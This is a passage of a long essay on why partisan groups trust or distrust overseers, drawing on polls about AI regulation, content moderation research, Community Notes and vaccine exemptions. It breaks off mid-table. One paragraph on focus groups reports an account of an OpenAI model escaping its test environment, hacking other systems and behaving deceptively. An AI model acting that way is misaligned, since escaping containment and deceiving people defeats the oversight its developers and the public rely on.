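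A small calculation shows how. Suppose an auditor reports that hiring software gives a résumé a lower score when it carries a woman's name, and two readers each start with a 50% belief that the software does this. The standard rule for revising a belief is

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of such a report if the software is biased ÷ chance of such a report if it is not)

A reader who trusts the auditor might put those chances at 90% and 10%, a ratio of 9, which raises belief to 90%. A reader who thinks the auditor condemns nearly every company might put them at 90% and 80%, a ratio of only 1.125, which raises belief to about 53%. The two readers started with the same belief, saw the same report and reasoned correctly, but their beliefs now differ by about 37 percentage points.

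The HPV results fit this account well. Few people can check claims about immunology, so it is reasonable for them to give more weight to a professor who seems to share their concerns. Strong prior beliefs can also reduce trust in an honest auditor. A reader who is 95% sure that the software is fair should think somewhat worse of whoever writes an adverse report. That looks exactly like the behaviour Kahan describes, so the two accounts are very hard to tell apart.

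Kahan and other colleagues tried to separate them in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Participants interpreted a small table of results, labelled for some as a skin-cream trial and for others as data on a gun-control law. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream version. On the gun-control version, they often went wrong when the correct answer went against their politics, and the most numerate were the most divided. That division was striking because ordinary reasoning should improve with skill.

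The result has not held up well. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with an analysis plan fixed in advance and found no clear evidence that numerate people were more partisan. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans. In three experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, Guess and Coppock (2020) found that people generally moved towards evidence they disliked instead of becoming more opposed to it. These studies weaken Kahan's wider theory more than his HPV finding, because ordinary updating can also explain why an expert's identity matters.

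This is encouraging for overseers, because an auditor can earn credibility with a record of fair work if people mostly judge a source by what they know of it. If people mostly protect their group, the auditor will lose that credibility whenever it reports something unwelcome.

### Fair procedure

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. People who saw these authorities as legitimate reported obeying the law more, and legitimacy mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their view of legitimacy depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they got the outcome they wanted. Fair treatment meant a chance to speak, consistent rules, respect, and some sign that the official meant well. Tyler's findings suggest that a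 regulator could keep a church school's trust even when ruling against it, if the regulator listens first and gives its reasons.

*Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2017) reviewed the research and concluded that it had not established that fair treatment by the police causes people to trust them more. People who already trust the police may remember being treated better. Randomised trials have given mixed results. Australian drivers thought better of the police after officers followed a courteous script at roadside breath tests, but when police in Scotland tried something similar, drivers' trust did not improve.

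Strong moral convictions also limit how much fair procedure can help. Skitka, Bauman and Lytle (2009) surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court ruled on Oregon's assisted-dying law. People with strong moral convictions about the issue trusted the court less beforehand, and afterwards judged the ruling's fairness largely by whether they agreed with it. This is a serious problem for overseers, because fair procedure helps least on the questions value communities care about most. Most people will also never deal with an AI regulator. A company's lawyers may notice that officials were courteous, but a congregation will hear about the case from the news or its pastor.

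### Where Americans agree about AI rules

Surveys on AI help to separate the four explanations, because researchers have asked about the goals of regulation, about specific rules and about the people who would enforce them. Four American polls are especially useful, and none of their publishers names an outside client:

- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago.
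- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults whom the centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed in June and July.
- Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) presents the survey company's own June poll of 1,690 adults.
- Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, draw on Pew Research Center surveys from the spring and summer of 2025.

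| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies should have to disclose safety test results | 90% | 88% | Verasight |
| Independent reviewers should check the most powerful models | 91% | 87% | Verasight |
| The government should be able to block a risky system | 83% | 80% | Verasight |
| The government should have the final say in safety disputes with companies | 53% | 52% | Verasight |
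| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| I trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | Anderson and Bishop |
| I trust the EU to regulate AI effectively | 54% | about 33% | Anderson and Bishop |

The parties differ by four points at most on testing, outside review and the power to block a release. Human control is just as popular. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the parties gave similar answers. Support this high deserves some caution, because it is easy to agree that companies should disclose safety tests when nobody mentions the cost or names the official in charge.

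In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. The survey firm Dynata put the proposals to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than ones aimed at innovation, a gap about four times the size of their preference for governments over companies, or for international over national rules. Neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted whether someone wanted AI regulated, but people who saw AI as a serious risk were more likely to want regulation.

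This counts against the idea that resistance to AI oversight comes from a general conservative dislike of regulation. It is weaker evidence about contested audits, because the proposals mentioned only "people's safety against AI harms", a goal that almost nobody opposes. An older German survey did show a political pattern. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people, conducted by the polling firm Forsa for the German government's press office. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political leaning and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. Politics probably matters more once people have an actual law to judge.

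### Support for safety and for shaping values

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, come closest to separating safety from contested values. In March 2024, they asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate the importance of four criteria when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

| Goal | United States | Germany |
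|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable answers | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias and treating groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans valued bias reduction almost as much as safety, and their support dropped only when AI was meant to promote a vision of society. In Germany, support was already lower for bias reduction. So fairness itself is not unpopular with Americans, although the question was about fairness in general, not any particular rule. Supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens rated all four goals higher than other people did.

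Support for promoting values may have been weak partly because the question did not say whose values the AI would promote. The study also concerned services that people choose for themselves, and they might be less willing to let a regulator impose the same goals on everyone. Goals also differed by party in the later AP-NORC poll, with Democrats putting more weight on protecting the environment and Republicans on economic growth and competition with China. On online speech, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) found that Republicans were much less willing than Democrats to have false posts removed, even when they agreed that the posts were false.

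Disagreement about values explains some distrust of AI overseers, mainly where an overseer goes beyond preventing harm, but it cannot explain distrust of a body that tests whether a model helps people build weapons.

### Leaders, companies and their influence

Republican voters do not simply follow their leaders on AI. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, yet 54% of Republicans think AI is moving too fast and 58% say the government has done too little to regulate it. The 58% is up from 53% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's previous survey, in February and March, though the increase could be due to chance.

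Party cues still have some effect. Verasight asked people about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, and randomly varied whether the question named him. Among Republicans, 59% supported the idea when his name was left out and 48% when it was included. Each version probably reached only a few hundred Republicans, so the true effect could be noticeably larger or smaller than 11 points. Even so, nearly half of Republicans supported the plan when told it was his.

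Company leaders seem to have little influence of this kind. In the same poll, 9% of people thought AI companies propose regulations because they genuinely want to protect the public, while 43% thought the proposals mainly benefit the companies. An overseer that relies on industry endorsements may gain less trust from them than it expects. New York's overseer partly relies on them when it enforces standards that companies write.

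### Trust that follows who governs

Americans divide by party much more clearly over whom they trust to oversee AI than over whether they want oversight. Worry about AI cannot explain the divide in trust, since 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew in June 2025 that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. A few months earlier, with Republicans in control of the White House and Congress, Republicans had been 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the US to regulate AI effectively. Democrats had been about 21 points more likely than Republicans to trust the European Union, which they trusted more than their own country.

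The pattern holds beyond the United States. Across 25 countries surveyed by Pew, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, ranging from 89% in India to 22% in Greece (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). In most of these countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than others. Those governments came from both left and right, so ideology alone is unlikely to be the cause.

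Trust in foreign regulators shows a similar division. Across the same 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37% the US and 27% China, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). IT-Online, a South African news site, reports from Pew's findings that Europeans who support right-wing populist parties were more likely than other Europeans to trust the US and less likely to trust the EU. Most of these supporters have never dealt with either regulator, so they seem to be judging each one by the political side that runs it.

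Each of these polls was taken at a single moment, so they can't show whether trust shifts with the party in power. Republicans might have trusted America more than the EU under any president. The best test would ask the same question before and after a change of government. Democrats' trust in the federal health agencies fell after the administration changed in 2025, but no one has yet shown a similar shift for AI. People's feelings about the technology also matter. In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, those who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country's regulation more, by 35 points in Greece.

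Even the party in power inspires limited confidence. Only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. People who trust neither party would not gain much confidence from a change of president. A CBS News poll found Republicans divided over whether government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, while most Democrats and independents doubted it.

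People can distrust the government's competence and still want it to decide. Only 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI well in 2025, but in Verasight's 2026 poll 53% of Democrats, almost the same share as Republicans, thought the government should have the final say over AI companies in a safety dispute. On this measure, federal oversight has more sociological legitimacy than Pew's trust figures suggest. Poll results also depend heavily on how pollsters describe the government. When Fox News offered voters a list of possible overseers, the tech industry came first with 28%, but 61% chose some part of government (26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president).

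### Telling people that an AI is biased

Polls cannot show whether suspected bias causes people to resist a message, because people who dislike a message may decide afterwards that its source is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this directly in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a common economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind truthfully in a three-round conversation.

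Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One saw no message. Another read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to balance them. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The last group read the same claim and saw facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photograph of him beside Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the reader was likely to dislike.

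With no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 among people who heard that the data leaned against them, and by 0.86 among those who also saw the material on Altman, 28% less than with no message. The share who completely abandoned the belief fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning about bias made almost no difference.

People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison see as a sign that it triggered partisan loyalty. That is possible, but other results fit suspected bias better. If loyalty were the main cause, the warnings should have worked best on strong partisans, on people who dislike the other party, and on those whose mistaken belief matched their own party's position. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference for any of these groups, although tests on smaller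 groups can miss real effects. Someone who suspects a slant also has a reason, apart from party loyalty, to check each claim and argue back.

The experiment tested a chatbot rather than a regulator, and participants spoke with it only once, but the results still offer overseers some guidance. Admitting that their tests are imperfect probably does them little harm, while a believable story that their staff work for the other side does a good deal. The warnings contained only true statements, so an auditor cannot avoid the problem just by correcting false rumours. However, the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect despite the warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject everything from a source they think is on the other side.

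### Support for specific rules

Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious give some idea of how these motives combine in conversation. On four days in July and August 2026, the firm asked conservative and liberal men and women to react to scripts about AI risk. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name the client. Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules, so its findings show more about what persuades people than about what they thought beforehand.

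In July the scripts cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, including Altman and Elon Musk. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and the account was far more persuasive than the warnings. This again fits ordinary updating, because participants changed their minds when the evidence no longer depended on people whose motives they doubted.

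Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and were suspicious of bureaucracy. They responded better to specific measures, such as government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and an emergency off switch, than to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Her question would apply under either party, and a regulator could not resolve her concern just by choosing popular rules.

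## Content moderation: when equal rules fall unequally on political groups

Overseers accused of taking sides usually reply that they apply the same rules to everyone, as social media companies did for years when Republicans accused them of silencing conservatives. Researchers have since tested this claim in several ways, and much of the evidence supports the companies. Their system still failed, because many critics disliked the rules themselves and others distrusted the people who applied them.

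### Who decided, and who advised them

By 2020 the largest platforms relied on automated systems and paid contractors to check posts against company rules. The platforms deleted some posts, labelled others as misleading or showed them to fewer people, and suspended accounts that kept breaking the rules. Facebook also paid outside fact-checking organisations to rate popular claims, and set up an Oversight Board to review disputed decisions. Health agencies, election officials and academics advised the platforms. During the 2020 election, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to the platforms.

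The companies made the final decisions, but many conservatives already distrusted the people advising them. The official view could also change. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that humans had made the virus that causes COVID-19. It dropped the ban in May, while the US government was re-examining a possible laboratory origin.

### What the parties disagreed about

*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) considers three reasons why Democrats and Republicans might disagree about removing a post. They may disagree about whether it is false (a "fact gap"), they may want to keep falsehoods that help their own side ("party promotion"), or they may agree that it is false but disagree about whether a company should remove it (a "preference gap").

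In the summer of 2021, the polling firm Ipsos showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false political headlines each, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other. Participants read that fact-checkers had found both headlines false.

| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
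| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Most of the disagreement was a preference gap. Republicans were no more likely to want to remove headlines that hurt their own party than ones that helped it. Democrats somewhat favoured their own side, since 75% wanted to remove a headline that suited Republicans and 64% wanted to remove one that suited Democrats.

Appel and colleagues told participants that the headlines were false, but participants rated about a fifth of them as accurate anyway. Among those who agreed that a headline was inaccurate, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, also found that the partisan difference remained among people with accurate beliefs. The parties' factual beliefs converged on only one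 of the study's four topics, Holocaust denial, and they still differed by about 30 points on whether to remove it.

The preference gap may come from deep moral values or from party leaders, and the experiment does not show which. Appel and colleagues cite an older study in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans, which suggests that leaders and circumstances matter. The survey took place months after Twitter and Facebook suspended President Trump, which may also have widened the gap. The question covered only removal, the harshest option, so the parties might have been closer on labels.

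Better fact-checking can't close a preference gap, whatever the gap's cause. Most Republicans would still have seen a platform as a censor even if it had never made a factual mistake. Their view isn't unreasonable, since someone can be sure that a headline is false and still not want a company to have the power to delete whatever it judges false.

### Unequal suspensions and unequal behaviour

The complaint of bias rested partly on differences in suspension rates. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* by Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues, who sampled 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020. Half had posted #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

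The researchers then compared what the two groups had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, and by their ratings the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Because critics say that fact-checkers lean left, the researchers also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people with equal numbers from each side, and the result was much the same. They found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

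An example with invented figures shows how an impartial platform could suspend one political group far more often than another. Suppose it ignores politics and suspends 40% of accounts that often share false stories and 1% of all others. If 9% of one group and 48% of the other often share false stories, the platform will suspend 4.5% of the first group and 19.7% of the second, almost exactly the rates on Twitter.

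The gap in suspensions therefore does not prove bias, but the researchers accept that their analysis does not rule it out. A direct test would compare accounts from the two sides that had behaved in the same way, and would require knowing why Twitter suspended each one. The study measured links to unreliable sites, but Twitter also suspended people for many other reasons. The users studied were also unusually political, so the results do not describe conservatives in general.

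Using balanced raters addresses the objection that the definition of low-quality news was partisan, but it does not address the preference gap. A Republican may accept every rating and still think people should not lose their accounts for sharing low-quality news.

Facebook removals show a similar pattern. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined posts from the weeks around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and found that removals probably fell disproportionately on right-leaning pages. Pages with a reputation for misinformation accounted for 66.1% of engagement, such as likes and comments, with removed posts, but only 28.2% of engagement with posts that stayed up. These reputations applied to pages, not individual posts, so some removed posts may have been accurate.

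This argument resembles the one about hiring software, with the sides reversed. Conservatives cite the unequal outcome as evidence of unfairness, and their opponents reply that the users behaved differently. A person could consistently treat unequal outcomes as evidence of unfairness in one case but not the other by arguing that the causes differ, but would need evidence about those causes.

### How much a good process helps

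Research on fair procedure by Tom Tyler and others suggests that companies could still make unwelcome decisions easier to accept by improving the process. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 93 American Facebook users. Each person saw four decisions about real posts, chosen because people disagreed strongly about them. The researchers randomly varied whether each post stayed up and who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of ordinary users. Participants then answered five questions about the decision-maker, including whether it was trustworthy and fair, and their answers were combined into a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

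Expert panels scored highest, 1.8 points above algorithms and 1.7 above juries, though their 1.0-point lead over contractors could be due to chance. The researchers had expected juries to do best because they are independent and democratic, but many participants worried that jurors would apply their own opinions. Participants were divided on algorithms, which 51% called the most impartial option and 34% the least trustworthy.

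Agreement with the decision mattered far more than any of this. The gap between people who most disliked an outcome and those who most liked it was about 7.4 points, four times the gap between experts and algorithms. Expert panels didn't noticeably reduce the effect of disagreement, although that is the benefit a company would most want from them.

The sample was small enough that the study could easily have missed a modest cushioning effect. Participants also read only a short description of each process and judged one decision by it, so the study could not capture the trust that a court or regulator earns over many years, partly from people who win some cases and lose others. Still, the experiment suggests that a new AI overseer cannot expect an expert board to protect it when it makes its first unpopular ruling.

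### How Community Notes works

Twitter, now called X, tried a different approach, which requires people who usually disagree to agree on a correction before it appears. It began testing the system, then named Birdwatch, in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a threshold that a determined group from one side could reach.

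X replaced this rule in February 2022 with what researchers call a bridging algorithm. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how it works. It predicts every rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

where

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous this particular rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is once the other terms have been taken out.
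- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints.

A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The software searches for the values that best reproduce all past ratings. It isn't given people's party affiliations. It places people at opposite ends of the scale because they have tended to rate the same notes differently.

Only i_n counts as the note's score. As a simplified example, suppose every rater is at +1 or −1 on the scale, and μ + i_u = 0.3 for everyone. A partisan note gets 100 ratings, 90 from people at +1, who all find it helpful, and 10 from people at −1, none of whom do. With 90% approval, it would have passed the old rule. The software fits these ratings exactly with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The score stays at 0.2 no matter how many more people at +1 find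 the note helpful. A second note, which 80% of each side finds helpful, would have failed the old rule, but its ratings average 0.8 on both sides, so f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note now needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint position between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear under a post. It must also pass further checks. The second note would qualify, but the partisan one would not.

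The system also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that a note's score is its underlying helpfulness multiplied by k/(k + 8.97), where k is the number of ratings. A note with an underlying helpfulness of 0.8 therefore needs 9 ratings to reach 0.40, one at 0.6 needs 18, and one at 0.5 needs 36. This protects the system against flukes and small organised groups, but it also holds back many good notes. Of nearly 530,000 notes that had passed every other main test, about a third would have qualified if they had received enough additional ratings of the same quality.

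### Trust, coverage and partisan balance

Community Notes does well on trust, perhaps because its notes explain their verdicts rather than because users write them, as its supporters argue. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans a set of posts. Each participant saw the misleading posts with a bare warning from experts, a bare warning from other users, or a full community note. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert warning, 0.57 for the users' warning and 0.63 for the note. Trump supporters rated notes at 0.58 and Biden supporters at 0.68. Since the users' warning did no better than the experts', the gain seems to have come from the explanation, which fact-checkers or an AI auditor could also provide.

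The rating system may also have changed how volunteers behave. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the 2022 switch. Volunteers split less neatly into two opposing camps afterwards, and a score measuring this split fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Outside judges did not find the notes significantly more helpful. Other things changed on the platform at the same time, so the algorithm may not be the cause of the changes in behavior.

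Requiring agreement keeps most notes from appearing. X publishes about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the post, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes 6% of the notes on its own version. Since 2025, X has also let AI accounts write notes, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes. This produces more notes, but human volunteers still have to rate them.

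*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) used 1.9 million notes and political data on 13 countries to conclude that Community Notes coverage is weakest where the political sides are furthest apart. The rule for publishing notes gives each side something close to a veto, even over a fact that anyone can check. For example, in June 2026 a false claim spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Volunteers wrote fifty notes to correct it and none appeared, according to Renée DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. DiResta used to be research director of the Stanford Internet Observatory and so has a stake in the argument, but the missing notes are a matter of record.

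Community notes may also overlook smaller groups. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X's algorithm places everyone on a single scale. In the United States, that scale mostly follows the party divide. People at both ends could approve a note that misrepresents a religious minority belonging to neither. Meta's Oversight Board has warned that community notes could favour dominant political, ethnic or linguistic groups in some countries.

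*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) gives the most telling evidence on the complaint of bias. It covers 218,382 notes proposed in English from January 2023 to June 2024, about 60% of them on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that were published because raters from both sides found them helpful, 70% were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats' posts.

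Neither the number of Republicans on X nor bias among volunteers explains the gap. Republicans did not outnumber Democrats, according to a random sample of posts. If left-leaning volunteers had been targeting Republicans, the algorithm should have blocked many of their notes and narrowed the gap. Instead, the gap widened because raters approved 10.4% of notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. A published note shows that both sides found the correction helpful, but it doesn't quite prove that the post was false. Still, the system that Elon Musk, X's conservative owner, championed as an alternative to biased fact-checkers also corrects Republicans more often.

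Impartial enforcement can produce very unequal results. An AI overseer should expect this and explain it before publishing its first figures.

### How the earlier system came apart

This research came too late to calm the dispute, and it might not have done so anyway. In May 2022 the attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration. Several social media users later joined them, including the health economist Jay Bhattacharya. They argued that federal officials had violated the First Amendment by pressing platforms to remove lawful posts about COVID-19 and elections. In July 2023 a federal judge barred many agencies from most contact with the platforms about such posts. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that some officials had probably gone beyond persuasion into coercion.

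The Supreme Court threw out the order in *Murthy v. Missouri* on 26 June 2024, by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own judgement, had caused the restrictions on them or were likely to cause more. The platforms had begun to restrict similar posts before the officials contacted them. The court did not decide whether the government had coerced anyone. The three dissenting justices thought the officials had acted unconstitutionally.

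By then a Republican-led House committee had demanded documents from the Stanford Internet Observatory and other research groups, and activists had sued the observatory over its election work. In June 2024 Stanford let the contracts of several staff members lapse, including DiResta's, and the observatory lost most of its capacity. Stanford denied that it was giving in to outside pressure. The State Department's centre for countering foreign propaganda closed that December after Congress declined to renew it. Opponents got these results through legal costs and lost funding, without needing to win in court. This is a clear case of hollowing out, because the law that allowed the research never changed.

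On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered federal officials not to restrict Americans' speech and told the attorney general to investigate the previous administration's dealings with platforms. Bhattacharya soon became director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the agencies criticised in the lawsuit.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already announced on 7 January 2025 that the company would end its US fact-checking programme and adopt community notes, saying that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta loosened its rules on immigration and gender at the same time. Zuckerberg called the recent election a cultural tipping point, and later that month Meta agreed to pay Trump to settle a lawsuit over his 2021 suspension. The timing suggests that the change of government influenced Meta at least as much as any evidence about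 fact-checkers. Meta did not consult its own Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*.

Meta asked its Oversight Board about expanding community notes to other countries. In March 2026 the board advised against a blanket rollout, citing dangers in conflict zones, in repressive states and around elections, according to Tech Policy Press (*Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). Laprevotte reports that Meta has since concluded that the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

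Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, states that the company still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, and that outside partners still help identify it. Meta stopped judging whether ordinary political claims were true, the part of the earlier system that divided the parties most, and kept the rules against direct harm. That is encouraging for AI tests that focus on catastrophic accidents, but less so for audits of political balance.

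### The dispute with Europe

The European Union has kept regulating platforms through its Digital Services Act, which since 2023 has required the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their services create and to pay for a yearly independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The act mostly leaves the definition of illegal speech to other laws, but the risks it covers include harm to "civic discourse", a phrase that gives officials a lot of discretion.

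American critics had one good example of how an official might misuse discretion under the EU's Digital Services Act. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for the act, published a letter warning Elon Musk about X's legal duties, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on the platform. The European Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with colleagues. In Munich the following February, Vice President JD Vance accused European governments of censorship, and Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

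The commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, on 5 December 2025. It objected to how X sold the blue ticks that had once marked verified accounts, to gaps in X's public record of advertisements, and to X's refusal to give researchers access to data. None of these objections required X to remove any posts. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, still described the fine as an attack on American platforms and the American people. Later that month the State Department barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor.

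The reaction to the fine shows that even transparency rules can come under political attack. X's defenders could treat a rule about advertising records as censorship because they already distrusted the regulator enforcing it. After Breton's letter, the regulator will find that distrust hard to overcome, even when its decisions are narrow and well founded.

The dispute has since reached AI. In January 2026 the commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding its chatbot, Grok, to the platform. Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including some that appeared to show children. American politicians of both parties have long backed laws against such material, so this case will be harder to portray as an attack on conservative speech.

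## Vaccine regulation: exemptions, mandates and a change of control at the agencies

Social media companies could do little besides enforce a rule or drop it. Vaccine regulators can also keep a rule for most people and exempt those who object on grounds of conscience. Governments have offered such exemptions for more than a century, so there is good evidence on whether they help a contested mandate survive or gradually weaken it. American vaccine policy also provides evidence on what happens when groups that distrust a regulator gain control of it. In February 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime campaigner against vaccines, became health secretary and took charge of the agencies he had attacked, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

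### England's conscience clause

Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853. Later acts brought in vaccination officers and let magistrates fine the same parents repeatedly over the same child. Parents who would not pay could lose their furniture or go to prison. This hurt working-class families most, since richer ones could afford the fines. Some objectors thought vaccination defied God's will, and others resented officials' power over their children. Many feared the vaccine, with some reason. Doctors often took material from one child's arm to vaccinate the next, and this occasionally passed on other infections.

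Leicester became the centre of resistance. Its magistrates heard thousands of cases, and in March 1885 a protest drew tens of thousands of people. Voters then elected local officials who stopped prosecuting, although the law remained in effect. Instead of relying on vaccination, Leicester's doctors required prompt reporting of cases, sent patients to an isolation hospital, quarantined their contacts and disinfected their homes. When smallpox arrived in 1892, Leicester had fewer cases for its size than well-vaccinated Warrington, although unvaccinated children made up a large share of the dead.

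A royal commission concluded in 1896 that vaccination worked but that repeated penalties should end. The Vaccination Act of 1898 added a conscience clause, which let parents obtain an exemption if they satisfied magistrates that they sincerely believed vaccination would harm their child. Magistrates issued more than 200,000 certificates within about a year. Some magistrates refused to issue them, so in 1907 Parliament let parents make a simple declaration instead. By the 1930s only a minority of babies were being vaccinated, and compulsion ended in 1948.

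The clause ended most prosecutions and kept the law in force for another 50 years, but the law compelled fewer and fewer people. England could tolerate this because smallpox spreads less easily than many childhood diseases and patients are rarely infectious before they look ill, so there is time to isolate them. People with measles, by contrast, spread it for about four days before the rash appears.

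### How many refusals a measles rule can bear

Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune, one case infects only R0 × (1 − v) others. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, so the immune share has to be above

1 − 1/R0

The herd immunity threshold for smallpox, which has an R0 of roughly 3.5 to 6, is between 71% and 83%. For measles, with R0 usually estimated at 12 to 18, it is about 92% to 94%.

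Two doses of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) are 97% effective against measles, according to the CDC (2026), so vaccination coverage has to be the herd immunity threshold divided by 0.97.

| R0 | Share who must be immune | Coverage needed | Refusals the rule can bear |
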